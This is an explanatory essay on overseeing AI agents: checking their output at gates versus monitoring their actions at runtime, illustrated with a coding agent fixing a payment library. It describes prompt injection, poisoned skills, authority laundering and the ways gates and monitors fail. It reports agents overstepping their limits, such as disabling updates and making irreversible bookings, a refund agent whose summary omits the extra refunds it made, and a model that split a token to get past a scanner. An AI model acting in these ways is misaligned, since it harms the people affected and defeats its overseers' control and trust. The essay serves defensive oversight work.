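# Checking what AI agents produce or watching what they do: oversight of agents that act through trusted channels

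## Agents, artefacts, actions and trusted channels

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, running commands and writing files. The model picks the next step, and ordinary software around it (the scaffolding) carries out the step and returns the result. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, defines agent systems similarly and adds that organisations can run them with little or no human oversight.

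An agent needs accounts, keys and permissions to do useful work. Once it has them, it can cause harm without breaking into anything, because other systems already accept what its account sends. The people responsible for an agent can examine the things it produces before anyone relies on them, watch what it does while it works, or do both. Specialists disagree about how much people can rely on each kind of check.

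### A coding agent and a date bug

Suppose a company maintains a software library that processes payments, and the library gets some dates wrong. An engineer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent has write access to the library's code repository. It also holds a release token, a secret string that lets anyone who has it publish a new version to customers.

The agent reads the code, runs the tests, edits a file and submits a patch (a set of changed lines). An action is one thing the agent does that can affect the world outside the model, such as a command, network request or file write. The trace, also called a trajectory or an execution path, is the ordered record of the agent's actions and their results. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a sequence of pairs, (a₁, obs₁), (a₂, obs₂) and so on, where each a is an action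 and each obs is what the environment returned. The model chooses its next action based on the user's request, the trace so far and any memory it keeps from earlier sessions. The choice is partly random, so two runs on the same bug can go differently. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reports tasks that took from a handful of steps to thousands.

The patch is an artefact, a fixed object that someone can examine. Draft messages, software packages and files of model weights are also artefacts. A reviewer can go back to an artefact as often as necessary, but after an action only its effects and whatever somebody logged remain.

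A policy is a stated rule that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. "No key may leave the company's network" is a policy about actions, and "two engineers must approve any change to the payment code" is a policy about artefacts. Kaptein and colleagues use the word more broadly, for a function that takes the agent's identity, the steps so far, the proposed next step and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability of a violation.

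The date fix can go wrong in several ways, and three of them are worth keeping apart:

- Variant A: the patch is clean and fixes the bug, but during the work the agent copies a credential (a password or key) to an outside server.
- Variant B: every action is ordinary, but the patch weakens a signature check, the code by which the library confirms that a payment instruction is genuine.
- Variant C: each step and each file is acceptable alone. The agent raises the version number, updates the list of changes, builds a package and uses its release token, all of which the company's rules allow. Together these steps publish a release that nobody asked for.

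A reviewer who examines only the patch in variant A will find nothing wrong, because the harm is in the trace. In variant B the trace looks ordinary unless the reviewer also studies the content of the edit. Variant C can be detected only by examining the steps together and comparing them with the request. Kaptein and colleagues give a simpler example of the same kind, in which reading a database is harmless but an external email sent afterwards may carry confidential records out of the company. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) uses the term "authority laundering" for such chains, in which every step is permissible but the person in charge would have refused the result.

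### What logins, signatures and permissions establish

A trusted channel is a route whose traffic people or systems accept because of who sends it or what permission it carries. For example, a repository accepts an agent's patch because the agent's account has write access. Customers' machines accept a company's release because it carries the company's signature, and the company's network lets the agent's requests out because they come from an approved machine.

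Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish authentication from authorisation, which people often confuse. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether the rules allow that party to make it. Logins and digital signatures are forms of authentication, and a signature also confirms that nobody has altered the file since it was signed. A permission check is a form of authorisation.

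None of these can record the purpose of the work. Surapani and colleagues point out that permissions such as `email.send` or `files.read` do not specify the task, the permitted recipients or when the permission should expire. A user who types "triage these tickets" has stated a goal, but that goal does not determine an exact list of allowed operations. Stronger credentials do not solve this problem. A token that works only together with a secret key is harder for a thief to replay, but it does not ensure that the model picked a tool for an authorised purpose. In the payment example, the release token establishes that its holder may publish, but it does not limit that permission to a date fix.

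Computer scientists described a version of this problem, called the "confused deputy", long before language models existed. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines it by four conditions: a user lacks some privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. In the classic case, a FORTRAN compiler had permission to write usage statistics into a system directory. A user named the billing file in that directory as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the file. The permission check passed because the compiler was allowed to write there. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the same problem in AI agents, where an authorized agent is used in a way that was not intended.

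The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, gives a more recent example. An update agent has broad write access to company devices. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The agencies also warn that when an agent misuses its access under a trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

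Human developers raise the same difficulty. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for protecting software on its way from authors to users, and its *Source integrity threats* include an authorised developer making an unauthorised change. SLSA's *Threats and mitigations* acknowledges that an organisation's intent is "difficult to define" and approximates it as approval from two authorised people. This approximation can fail, as in SLSA's example of a project that exempts documentation from the two-person rule, where an attacker submits a malicious program named `help.md`. The change complies with all the project's written policies, and a user may later run the file.

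Siu and colleagues treat the gap as general. The same command to delete a file may be housekeeping or sabotage, depending on who asked for it and why. They therefore judge an action against its context: the request, the trace, the agent's memory, the state of the environment, the sources the agent has reason to trust and the permissions in force. Their scheme depends on knowing which input led to an action and which objective the model was pursuing. An overseer can't look these facts up and has to infer them from the workings of a neural network.

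Narrower permissions would help in part. Without a release token, the agent could not have published anything in variant C. But the agent needs write access to fix a bug in the library, and variant B requires only that access.

### Four ways a problem enters

In a prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. SQL injection, an older attack, has a reliable cure because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and he thinks prompt injection may never have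 an equivalent cure. In the payment example, the hidden text could be in a customer's bug report and request the credential of variant A. The instructions can also come from another agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and asks a second agent to act for it. The second agent tends to comply because developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind an instruction.

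Poisoned components are harmful parts of the agent itself or of what it loads. Agents load tools, software packages and skill files (bundles of instructions and code for a particular kind of job), many of them written by strangers. The think tank FDD (2026) cites a count by the security firm Koi.ai, which analysed about 10,700 skills on the marketplace ClawHub in February 2026 and found 824, nearly 8 per cent, to be harmful or unauthorised. This is one firm's count on one marketplace, and it doesn't measure how often companies install such skills. The model itself can also be poisoned, and the NIST notice lists both corrupted training data and deliberately planted backdoors. The distinction between a poisoned component and an injected instruction is sometimes unclear, because a tool's description is also text that the model reads.

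Sometimes an agent goes beyond its task without any attacker involved. The six agencies describe an agent assigned to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. In a real case from August 2026, reported by ABC News and relayed by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an assistant booking gym classes reserved them beyond the permitted period and took another customer off a waiting list, which it could not undo. The coding agent might likewise conclude that customers need the date fix quickly and publish the release of variant C.

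An agent can make an honest mistake, without an attacker's influence or excessive zeal, by misreading an ambiguous request or filling a gap in its knowledge with something plausible. For instance, it might produce variant B by correcting the date routine without noticing that the signature check used the old routine to reject expired signatures.

These pairings are only examples. A hidden instruction or a backdoored model could produce exactly the same patch as the mistake about expired signatures. A reviewer can therefore reject the patch without knowing what caused it. The cause matters more when the company decides what to do next, because an attacker who fails once can try again with a better disguise.

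### What the agent makes and what it is made from

Patches, messages and packages are artefacts that the agent produces. Other artefacts go into the agent itself: its weights (the numbers set by training), its prompts (including standing instructions from the developer), its skill files, and the descriptions it reads to learn what each tool does. People can examine all of these without running the agent. They review the patch to check one change to one library, but they inspect the weights or a skill file to learn what the agent may do on many tasks that nobody has set yet.

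Checking a system's parts leaves its behaviour uncertain. In *Beyond Component Testing*, a mapping study of 262 papers, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) argue that failures often arise from the way planner, memory, tools and users interact, so sound components are not enough to show that the system is sound. The parts also change. Surapani and colleagues note that when the operator of a tool server rewrites its descriptions, or an agent gains a new tool, the agent may be able to do more even though nobody has deployed new code. They recommend fresh approval after each such change.

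An agent can move an artefact from one group to the other. Kaptein and colleagues mention an agent that writes its own helper function for sending email, bypassing the email tool its owners control. The function is a product of the agent's work that then becomes part of its equipment.

### When a check can happen

Overseers can check before the run, at each step, before the result takes effect, and afterwards.

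| Moment | What an overseer can examine | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Weights, prompts, skill files, tool descriptions, permissions | Whether a date fix calls for a release token |
| At each step | The proposed action and the trace so far | The request that would carry the credential to the outside server |
| Before the result takes effect | The finished artefact | The changed lines in the signature check |
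| Afterwards | The full trace, the artefact and its effects | The unrequested release, which some customers may have installed |

A runtime monitor is a program, model or person that observes an agent's actions as it works and may be able to stop them. It can judge each action by itself (step-level monitoring) or the whole trace so far (trajectory-level monitoring). Permission checks can also happen at each step, though some systems run them only at start-up. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker can then exploit an "allow" decision that is out of date.

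A gate is a point that an artefact cannot pass until a check accepts it, such as a code review before the patch joins the main version of the library. The same check can be both a gate and a monitor. A company that holds every release for approval is both checking an artefact and stopping an action, because publishing a release is an action and is also when the package takes effect. Copying the credential in variant A involves no such hold. The request takes effect as soon as it is sent, so the gate on the patch comes too late to stop it.

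How much a check after the event helps depends on what people can still reverse. The company can remove a bad patch from its repository and cancel a stolen credential, but it cannot retrieve the stolen copy or undo what someone did with it before the company cancelled it. In its notice, NIST asks developers what progress they have made in rolling back an agent's unwanted actions, or whole sequences of them.

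## The case for checking artefacts before they take effect

A patch that is waiting for review has not harmed anyone yet, so if a check finds a problem, the company can throw the patch away and has nothing to repair. The coding agent in the payment example may have run hundreds of commands before it submitted its date fix, but only the code in the patch will reach customers, and the reviewer has all the changed lines. The patch also stays the same during review, so the company can run a test suite and a scanning program on the same lines that two engineers read, then compare the results. Someone else can repeat the work a year later with a better scanner.

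Monitoring an agent's actions is harder than reviewing what it produces. A monitor sees each action once and has to judge it, often quickly, without seeing what the agent will do next. An agent can produce a bad patch through many different sequences of actions, but a reviewer who checks the patch before it takes effect only has to judge the patch itself.

### How a gate works

Under a strict gate, the agent works on a private copy of the repository. It can read the original but never has permission to change it.

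When the agent finishes, it hands over a patch, p. The system stores p where the agent cannot alter it and computes a hash, H(p), a short string that anyone can recompute from the file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The checks then run on the stored copy, and each approval refers to H(p) rather than to a description such as "the date fix". Finally, a separate process with write access computes the hash of the file it is about to apply, p′, and applies it only if H(p′) = H(p).

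Git, the version-control system that most software projects use, already identifies each commit by a hash that covers the whole project's contents at that point and its earlier history. Approving a commit therefore approves one exact version of the project, including the code around the changed lines.

### GitHub's staged outputs

GitHub (2026) released a system of this kind, Agentic Workflows, in public preview in June. An author describes a task in ordinary language, and a compiler turns the description into a fixed series of jobs. GitHub's engineers assume from the start that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will abuse legitimate channels (*Under the hood*, 2026).

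According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the agent runs in the first job with read-only permissions. To request a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a patch into a project, the agent calls a tool. The tool only checks the request's format and adds the request to a file, so the repository doesn't change. When the agent exits, the job uploads the file and the patch to GitHub's artefact storage. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft from October, forbids other routes for these requests, such as shared folders, because artefact storage makes tampering evident and keeps a log.

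A second job then checks for threats. A model with a security-focused prompt reads the requested operations, the patch and the original instructions. It has no write permission and no access to the first agent's running state. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the model reports whether it found a prompt injection, a leaked secret or a malicious patch. If it finds any of these, or if the detection job fails, the workflow stops before anything takes effect.

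Only the last stage has write permission, and GitHub's specification keeps that permission narrow. For example, a job that creates issues should not be able to open pull requests. Before it changes anything, the last stage checks the format of each request, counts the requests, cleans the text, filters links and confirms the target repository. If an agent requests four issues when its limit is three, none are created.

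This differs from the strict gate in a few ways. The last stage applies fixed rules to clean the text after the detection model has passed it, so a published comment can differ from the one the model read. By default, the detection model uses the same AI engine as the agent, and the workflow's author can switch it off. A new pull request is normally a draft that still needs review, but GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that some configurations publish content or merge pull requests automatically, in which case a person may never see the patch.

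### What each check establishes

A test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so a pass shows only that the code works on those inputs. In variant B, the tests of the date routine could all pass, and the patch would fail only if someone had also written a test that submits a payment instruction with a bad signature. A pass shows even less if the agent wrote the tests itself.

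A static analyser examines code without running it and searches for predefined patterns, such as a password in the source or a database query built from raw user input. A clean result means the analyser found none of those patterns. GitHub rates pattern-based scanning for leaked credentials as only moderately effective, because new formats evade it. No analyser can answer every question about what every program will do, however good its patterns are.

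Provenance is a verifiable record of who built an artefact, from what and by which process. Under SLSA, the supply-chain standard, the build service produces this record, which identifies the package by its hash. At SLSA's third build level, the service must also keep its signing key inaccessible to the build steps, so an agent that can edit the build script still cannot forge the record.

Sigstore, an open-source project, makes signatures easier to issue and check. The signer proves an identity, such as an email account or a particular automated workflow, and receives a certificate that expires within minutes, so the signer does not have to guard a key for years. The signature goes into a public log that does not allow deletions, so a company can look for signatures in its name that it did not make.

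A customer who checks all this learns that the package came from the company's repository through the company's build service. This guards against a swapped package or a tampered build but does not show that the package is harmless. If the reviewers accept the patch in variant B, the build service will compile the weakened signature check, record its true origin and sign it. The unrequested release in variant C would also have valid provenance if the agent used the normal build process. GitHub Agentic Workflows uses "provenance" for something more modest, a note that links each new issue or comment to the run that created it. An investigator can use the link to find the run, but it proves nothing about the content.

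A reviewing model reads the patch and can search the rest of the repository. It may find a problem that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a signature check that depends on the old date routine. Its approval is a judgement that can be wrong.

A person can make the same judgement and can also ask whether anybody wanted the change. A maintainer can refuse a patch simply because an agent wrote it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that, in repositories that require approvals, the developer who asked Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, for a change cannot supply the required approval, so another reviewer must. Since September 2026, though, administrators can let Copilot's own approval count towards the required number. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), this is off by default and administrators can restrict it to certain files. Copilot can also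 review pull requests from bots, including its own coding agent (GitHub, 2026). With settings like these, a company could believe that it has an independent review when closely related models wrote and checked the change.

### When something changes between check and use

Suppose an engineer approves the date fix at noon and the agent adds another commit at one o'clock. If the approval also covers later commits, the company will merge lines that nobody read. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

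GitHub cancels Copilot's approval when someone pushes new commits. In Agentic Workflows, GitHub also attaches a review to the commit that the reviewing agent saw, in case a newer one arrives during the review. The workflow's settings need the same protection, because someone could change a limit of one pull request to unlimited after the author compiles the workflow. The compiler therefore computes a hash of the settings, and the system checks it before the run.

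The effect of a patch can also change even if the patch itself doesn't. If it makes the build download "the latest version" of some package, customers may receive a different version from the one the reviewer examined. The usual remedy is to specify the package by its hash, as GitHub's compiler does for the outside components that a workflow uses.

GitHub's specification describes another attack, in which the trusted process picks up the wrong object. The agent can write to its own workspace, so it can plant a folder whose settings identify it as a different repository. A process that searches the workspace for the right copy might then take its changes from the planted folder. GitHub's main defence is to consult a list of copies that the compiler made before the agent started. The specification acknowledges that some risk remains and relies on review in the receiving repository to address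 it.

### How developers review agents' work

Some developers already check an agent's finished product far more than the work that led to it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the authors. Thirteen of the 17 had programmed for at least seven years, and twelve used agents every day.

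The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study discussed review after the run more than any other kind of oversight. They went through the changed lines file by file, ran tests, tried the software by hand and sometimes asked another model to judge the result. They rarely watched an agent at work. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. The researchers suspect this is partly because the developers divided their projects into small tasks, which agents finished quickly.

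How closely they read depended on the job. One developer approved every single line of code that would join a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. The study identifies four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One developer thought that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the source code at all.
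- They skimmed the output, the agent's explanations or its summary of the changes.
- They trusted the agent when the material was new to them. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that this person had not known a month earlier. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed.

These shortcuts weaken the argument that an artefact is easy to check because it does not change during review. A developer who reads the plan, test results or summary instead of the patch is often checking something the agent wrote. Corrections make the shortcuts more tempting, because the agent may alter other code while fixing one fault, and the developer then has to read everything again.

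The sample is small, comes mostly from one company and covers agents from more than a year ago. The developers also reported on themselves, so the data do not measure how many faults their shortcuts let through.

### How often reviewers find the fault

Most of the recent measurements concern models acting as reviewers, and the faults they review come from the ordinary history of software projects, not specifically from agents' work. The results may still carry over in part. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from agents and from people mostly did not differ significantly in how often they led to bugs, though the kinds of bugs may differ.

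*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called CRBugBench. Its public part has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects, and each task contains a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the merge and missed the other half, which came to light afterwards. The reviewing agent receives the change and the repository, with no hint that there is a bug, and ranks its findings by severity.

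The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6 per cent of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2 per cent of those found later, counting only its top five comments. Its average was 71.9 per cent, compared with 47.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, the February model. The 64.2 per cent figure matters most to a company that already has human reviewers, because those bugs had escaped human review. The paper also reports that people alone catch 50 per cent of the bugs and that people and the agent together catch 82.1 per cent. The 50 per cent figure follows from how the researchers built the benchmark, so it doesn't measure human skill.

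CRBugBench also weakens the claim that an artefact is complete. A patch contains every changed line, but its effect can depend on code elsewhere. After adjusting for other factors, the odds of detecting a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines. On 800 additional tasks from two large company repositories, where only 22.8 per cent of the bugs were visible in this way, performance fell by up to 25.5 per cent. The bug in the accidental form of variant B is not visible in the changed lines alone, because the reviewer has to discover that the signature check uses the date routine.

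Tests on security flaws give similar results. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 265 vulnerabilities in nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Their benchmark, SecPRBench, counts a vulnerability as found only if the reviewer explains its real cause. The models found between 32.5 and 78.1 per cent. In 68 per cent of the misses, the reviewer commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. A developer who acted on that comment might fix the wrong thing.

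Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to miss the same flaws. If the eight models in SecPRBench made independent errors, their miss rates would multiply to about 0.0002, and together they would be expected to miss far less than one of the 265 flaws, but all eight missed 23. Some flaws are hard for all of them, so another model's approval adds little assurance about those. This matters for the artefact view, which relies on several parties checking the same object. People and tests may miss different flaws from models, which makes them more useful additions than another model.

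Review agents scored lower on earlier benchmarks. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (March 2026) found that they identified only about 40 per cent of its issues. Those issues came from human review comments, however, so an agent could report a different, real fault and get no credit. In *CR-Bench* (March 2026), four agents found no memory faults, which the paper attributes to such faults usually appearing only when the program runs. That explanation may not hold generally, because the models tested on SecPRBench found nearly three in four memory-safety flaws on average but only about half of the logic errors.

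Planted faults can be harder to catch because an attacker can also write a reassuring description of the change. CRBugBench reports that agents trusted misleading descriptions even when nobody meant to deceive them. SecPRBench cites MalPR-Bench, a 2026 test with malicious pull requests, in which reviewers often blocked a request without identifying its flaw. Such a block still keeps the fault out, but a reviewer that objects for the wrong reason may also object to harmless changes. Neither CRBugBench nor SecPRBench measures how often that happens.

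There is less evidence about people who review agents' code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found an average of 3.6 human reviews and 0.43 requests for changes per Copilot pull request. It had review records for only about half of Copilot's pull requests, and the number of reviews is not a measure of how many faults reviewers missed.

### The three variants at the gate

A gate can stop variant B because the fault is in the patch. If the fault resembles those in these benchmarks, a leading model has roughly a two-in-three chance or better of identifying it, and tests and human readers may catch some of the faults the model misses.

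A gate on the patch alone misses variant C, because the agent publishes the package with its own release token. The company could instead give the token to a separate process that holds every release until someone approves it. The approver could then examine the release itself and ask who requested it.

Variant A also gets past a gate on the patch, because the harm is in the trace. Supporters of artefact checks can reasonably propose denying the agent both the credential and a way to send it. In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, the agent reaches the internet only through a firewall with a list of permitted domains. GitHub keeps the credentials for the language model and outside tools in separate containers, so the agent can use those services without holding the credentials. GitHub notes that an agent under an attacker's influence could still encode a secret in an issue, a comment or a pull request.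 But that text has to pass through the gate, where a scanner or reviewer may find the secret. The design therefore allows artefact checks to cover part of variant A.

Restricting a coding agent's access does not entirely remove the risk of leaks. The agent needs compilers, packages and usually some network access, and GitHub acknowledges a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility". The agent has to read the source code to fix a bug, even if that code is confidential, and a permitted domain may accept uploads. GitHub's threat model also excludes covert channels, which are hidden ways to pass information through permitted behaviour.

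The firewall is also a runtime control, since it allows or blocks each connection as the agent makes it. GitHub records network traffic and tool calls as well, because an agent with no secrets and no direct write access can still use its tools in ways nobody intended.

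## The case for monitoring actions as they happen

Some harms don't show up in the work an agent delivers. When the agent copies a credential in variant A, the repository stays the same. Reading a confidential file or sending a message can be just as hard to detect from the finished work. To stop these harms, a company has to catch the action itself.

Roli Bosch, in *You Cannot Inspect an AI System Into Trustworthiness*, describes a customer-service agent asked to refund one customer. The agent makes the refund, notices what looks like the same billing error on two other accounts and refunds those customers too. Its summary correctly reports the requested refund but omits the other two, which the company discovers three weeks later when it reconciles its accounts. There is some evidence that agents behave like this. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*,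 cite a benchmark called APEX-Harm, on which agents often delivered correct work but also took an unauthorised action.

Other harms, like the one in variant C, exist only in a sequence of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a real example in which a scanner blocked a model's attempt because it contained an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner had no whole token to detect.

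Some harms also depend on material that did not exist when anyone checked the files. If a company reviews the coding agent's prompts and tools on Monday, its review can't cover a bug report that an attacker writes on Tuesday. The security company Sysdig points out that an agent may also pick up a new skill or connection partway through its work (*Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, a product announcement in Help Net Security).

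### Evidence for each action

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems while they are in use. *Article 14 at runtime*, a user's post on a European Commission discussion forum, argues that approving a model before deployment can't meet this requirement for agents. In its example, an agent is allowed to read, export and delete data. Each action would pass a safety evaluation, but together they are a standard way to steal data.

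The post therefore recommends a decision, with a recorded reason, on every action that matters: permit it, send it to a person or refuse it. If the decision rests on a risk score, the overseer should also know how uncertain the score is. A score of 0.4 with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.85 may justify asking a person, even if the same score with a range of 0.35 to 0.45 does not. The decisions go into a log where hashes link the entries, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed.

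Remy Wehrung objected in the comments that the more basic question is why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. Wehrung added that regulators do not review every keystroke of every bank employee, and warned that excessive checking could make agents much less useful. Henri Sirkkavaara, defending the post, replied that banks do score every transaction and pass only a small fraction to people. He added that a company's reasons for granting permissions cannot be checked until there is a record of what the agent did with them. Both points seem right, since narrower permissions leave less to monitor but rarely remove everything an agent could misuse.

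In the position paper *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, Cruz (2026) argues that records alone are not enough, because people can use a log to explain a failure but not to repair it. Cruz calls for a separate layer of software that watches the agent and can change what it does while it is running.

Several advocates of this view build or sell monitors. The forum post recommends a tool that Sirkkavaara identifies as Vaara, an open-source monitor. Bosch founded Hermes Labs, which makes tools for observing what AI systems do, and Sysdig sells a commercial monitor. Bosch thinks the market favours inspecting artefacts, because a vendor can do it on a schedule without being present when the agent works. These interests are a reason to want independent tests of the products, though they don't make the argument wrong.

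### From a proposed action to a decision

A monitor can intercept actions in the agent's harness (also called the scaffolding), on the network or in the operating system, and the information available to it differs in each place.

| Interception point | What the monitor can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The tool, its arguments and its result | What a script does after the harness starts it, and calls that bypass the harness |
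| Network | The destination, the amount of data and sometimes its contents | Anything that happens on one machine |
| Operating system | Programs, file access and connections | The purpose of the work, and what happens inside remote services |

Sysdig's monitor covers both the harness and the kernel, the core of the operating system. According to Help Net Security, the company's early data show about seven processes recorded at the kernel level for each action in an agent's own log. The figure comes from a vendor, but it is plausible, since a single command to run a test suite can start many programs.

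Some interception points can hold an action until the monitor allows or blocks it, and others only report it. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, builds a monitoring system around this distinction. Only a point that can hold the request would prevent the copy in variant A.

Suppose the coding agent proposes the request that would carry the credential out of the company. With a monitor in the harness, the process goes like this:

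1. The harness holds the request.
2. The monitor records the tool, destination, contents and time, along with the task and permission under which the agent is working.
3. The monitor applies its rules to the request, or gives the request and the earlier trace to a model that judges them.
4. The monitor returns a decision, and the harness carries it out.
5. The harness records the outcome, because a request that the monitor allowed may still fail.

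A monitor can do more than allow or block an action. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a check and a response. In its example, a money transfer triggers a check of whether the recipient is a verified family member, and if not, the system asks the user. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a predefined action, or have the model examine the problem and plan a different step. Rules can apply before an action, after its result comes back and when the agent finishes.

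A monitor might also try to undo an action, but Ferrando does not count this as prevention. He proves that blocking prevents all unsafe effects under four conditions. Every effect must pass through a point that can hold it. The monitor must check requests one at a time against the true history, and it must reject every unsafe one. A rejection or a failure of the monitor must stop the action. A company breaks this last condition if it lets actions through whenever the monitor takes too long to respond. Rejecting every unsafe request is harder, because the rules must be right and the monitor must have the information it needs to apply them.

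### A small monitor for variant A

One example is the rule "no outside transmission after reading a secret". The monitor sorts every action into one of three kinds: reading a secret (r), sending something outside the company (s), and anything else (o). In temporal logic, a notation for rules about order, the rule is G(r → G ¬s). G means "from this point on, always", so the formula means that whenever the agent reads a secret, it never sends anything outside afterwards.

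A finite automaton can enforce this rule. It has a fixed set of states and moves between them as actions arrive. Here it needs three:

- q₀, no secret read yet. An r moves it to q₁, while s and o leave it in q₀.
- q₁, secret read. An s moves it to q₂, while r and o leave it in q₁.
- q₂, rule broken. Nothing moves it out of this state.

In variant A, the agent opens the date routine (o), runs the tests (o), reads a settings file that contains a credential (r), edits the date routine (o) and proposes a request to an outside server (s). The first two actions leave the automaton in q₀, the third moves it to q₁, and the fourth leaves it there. The fifth would move it to q₂, so the monitor refuses the request before the harness sends it.

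The monitor's next state depends on whether it tracks attempted or completed actions. Ferrando points out that a monitor that records the refused attempt as a violation would stay in q₂ and then reject everything, including a harmless edit. If the automaton tracks only completed actions, it returns to q₁ and the agent can finish the date fix. The company can still log the attempt separately, and probably should, because an attempt to send out a credential is a good reason to investigate.

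Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, generate automata like this one from written rules. Xiao and Liu are affiliated with a company, Sponsio Labs. Their system, ContrAgent, can use the same automaton to block actions as they happen or to grade a saved trace later. Both uses give the same verdict for rules like the one above, where any violation becomes definite at some point in the trace. They can differ for a rule such as "every request for a refund must eventually get an answer". A live monitor can't confirm a violation of this rule before the session ends, because the answer might still come.

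The automaton is simple, and most of the difficulty is in labelling the actions. Someone has to list which files contain secrets and which destinations are external. If the agent writes a script that reads the credential and sends it, the harness may record only one command and label it o. A monitor in the operating system would be more likely to detect both the read and the send.

The rule is also too strict for ordinary work. A coding agent may need to read a credential to log in to a private package store, then download a package from a public one. The download starts with an outgoing request, so the monitor would block it. The company could exempt some destinations or block only requests that contain data from the secret. The second option requires the monitor to know where data came from, and an attacker can interfere with that. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime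 Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested simple rules about the origin of data and found that a single planted line defeated them in 94 to 99 per cent of the runs they would otherwise have flagged. The rules worked again once the monitor tied each piece of data to the lookup that had produced it.

### How well written rules work

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a coding agent that received risky instructions in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. They report that their rules stopped over 90 per cent of the unsafe programs. They also report that the rules flagged 333 programs, 58 of which the researchers judged harmless after reading them. In a simulated household robot, the rules eliminated hazards in all ten categories, but the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.

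Wang and colleagues based these rules on descriptions of the risks they then tested, so the results are little evidence of how well the rules would catch risks nobody had thought of. They also asked OpenAI's o1 language model to write rules from a few examples. Its rules caught 87 per cent of the risky code in cases it had not seen.

General rules do worse. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two public collections of attacks on agents, AgentDojo and STAC, through a temporal-logic monitor with five rules. Each rule requires approval before some kind of risky action, such as deleting something or moving money. The rules flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks in AgentDojo and 71.8 per cent of the attacks in STAC, but also 29.3 per cent of AgentDojo's harmless runs.

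The rate of false alarms is high partly because AgentDojo's recorded traces contain no approvals, so a rule against unapproved payments flagged every payment. On banking tasks, the monitor flagged 97.4 per cent of successful attacks and 79.2 per cent of harmless runs. A company that records approvals could expect fewer false alarms, though we can't tell from this experiment how many fewer.

Kekatos and colleagues also measured when the warnings came. In 52.4 per cent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, usually only one call earlier. In 17.7 per cent it fired at that call, which is still early enough if the monitor can hold the call. In the remaining 29.9 per cent no rule fired.

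Checking different rules requires different information, so one monitor may not be enough. Ferrando gives the example of an agent that repairs computer systems after an incident. The agent must have a recent approval and a recent backup point before a repair, and it must not send reports to the wrong place or include secrets in them. One monitor tracks the order and age of the approvals and backups, and the other checks each report's text and destination. In a test with six unsafe requests and 28 safe ones, all six unsafe requests went through without monitors, two with either monitor alone, and none with both, and neither monitor blocked a safe request.

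This test was scripted, so no language model chose the actions, and Ferrando designed the requests around the two monitors' rules. It shows that the monitors can work together, but not how many real problems they would catch. A second test shows how easily a rule can fail when information is missing. When Ferrando removed the label that linked each approval to its incident, an approval for one incident let the agent send a report about another.

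### Models as monitors

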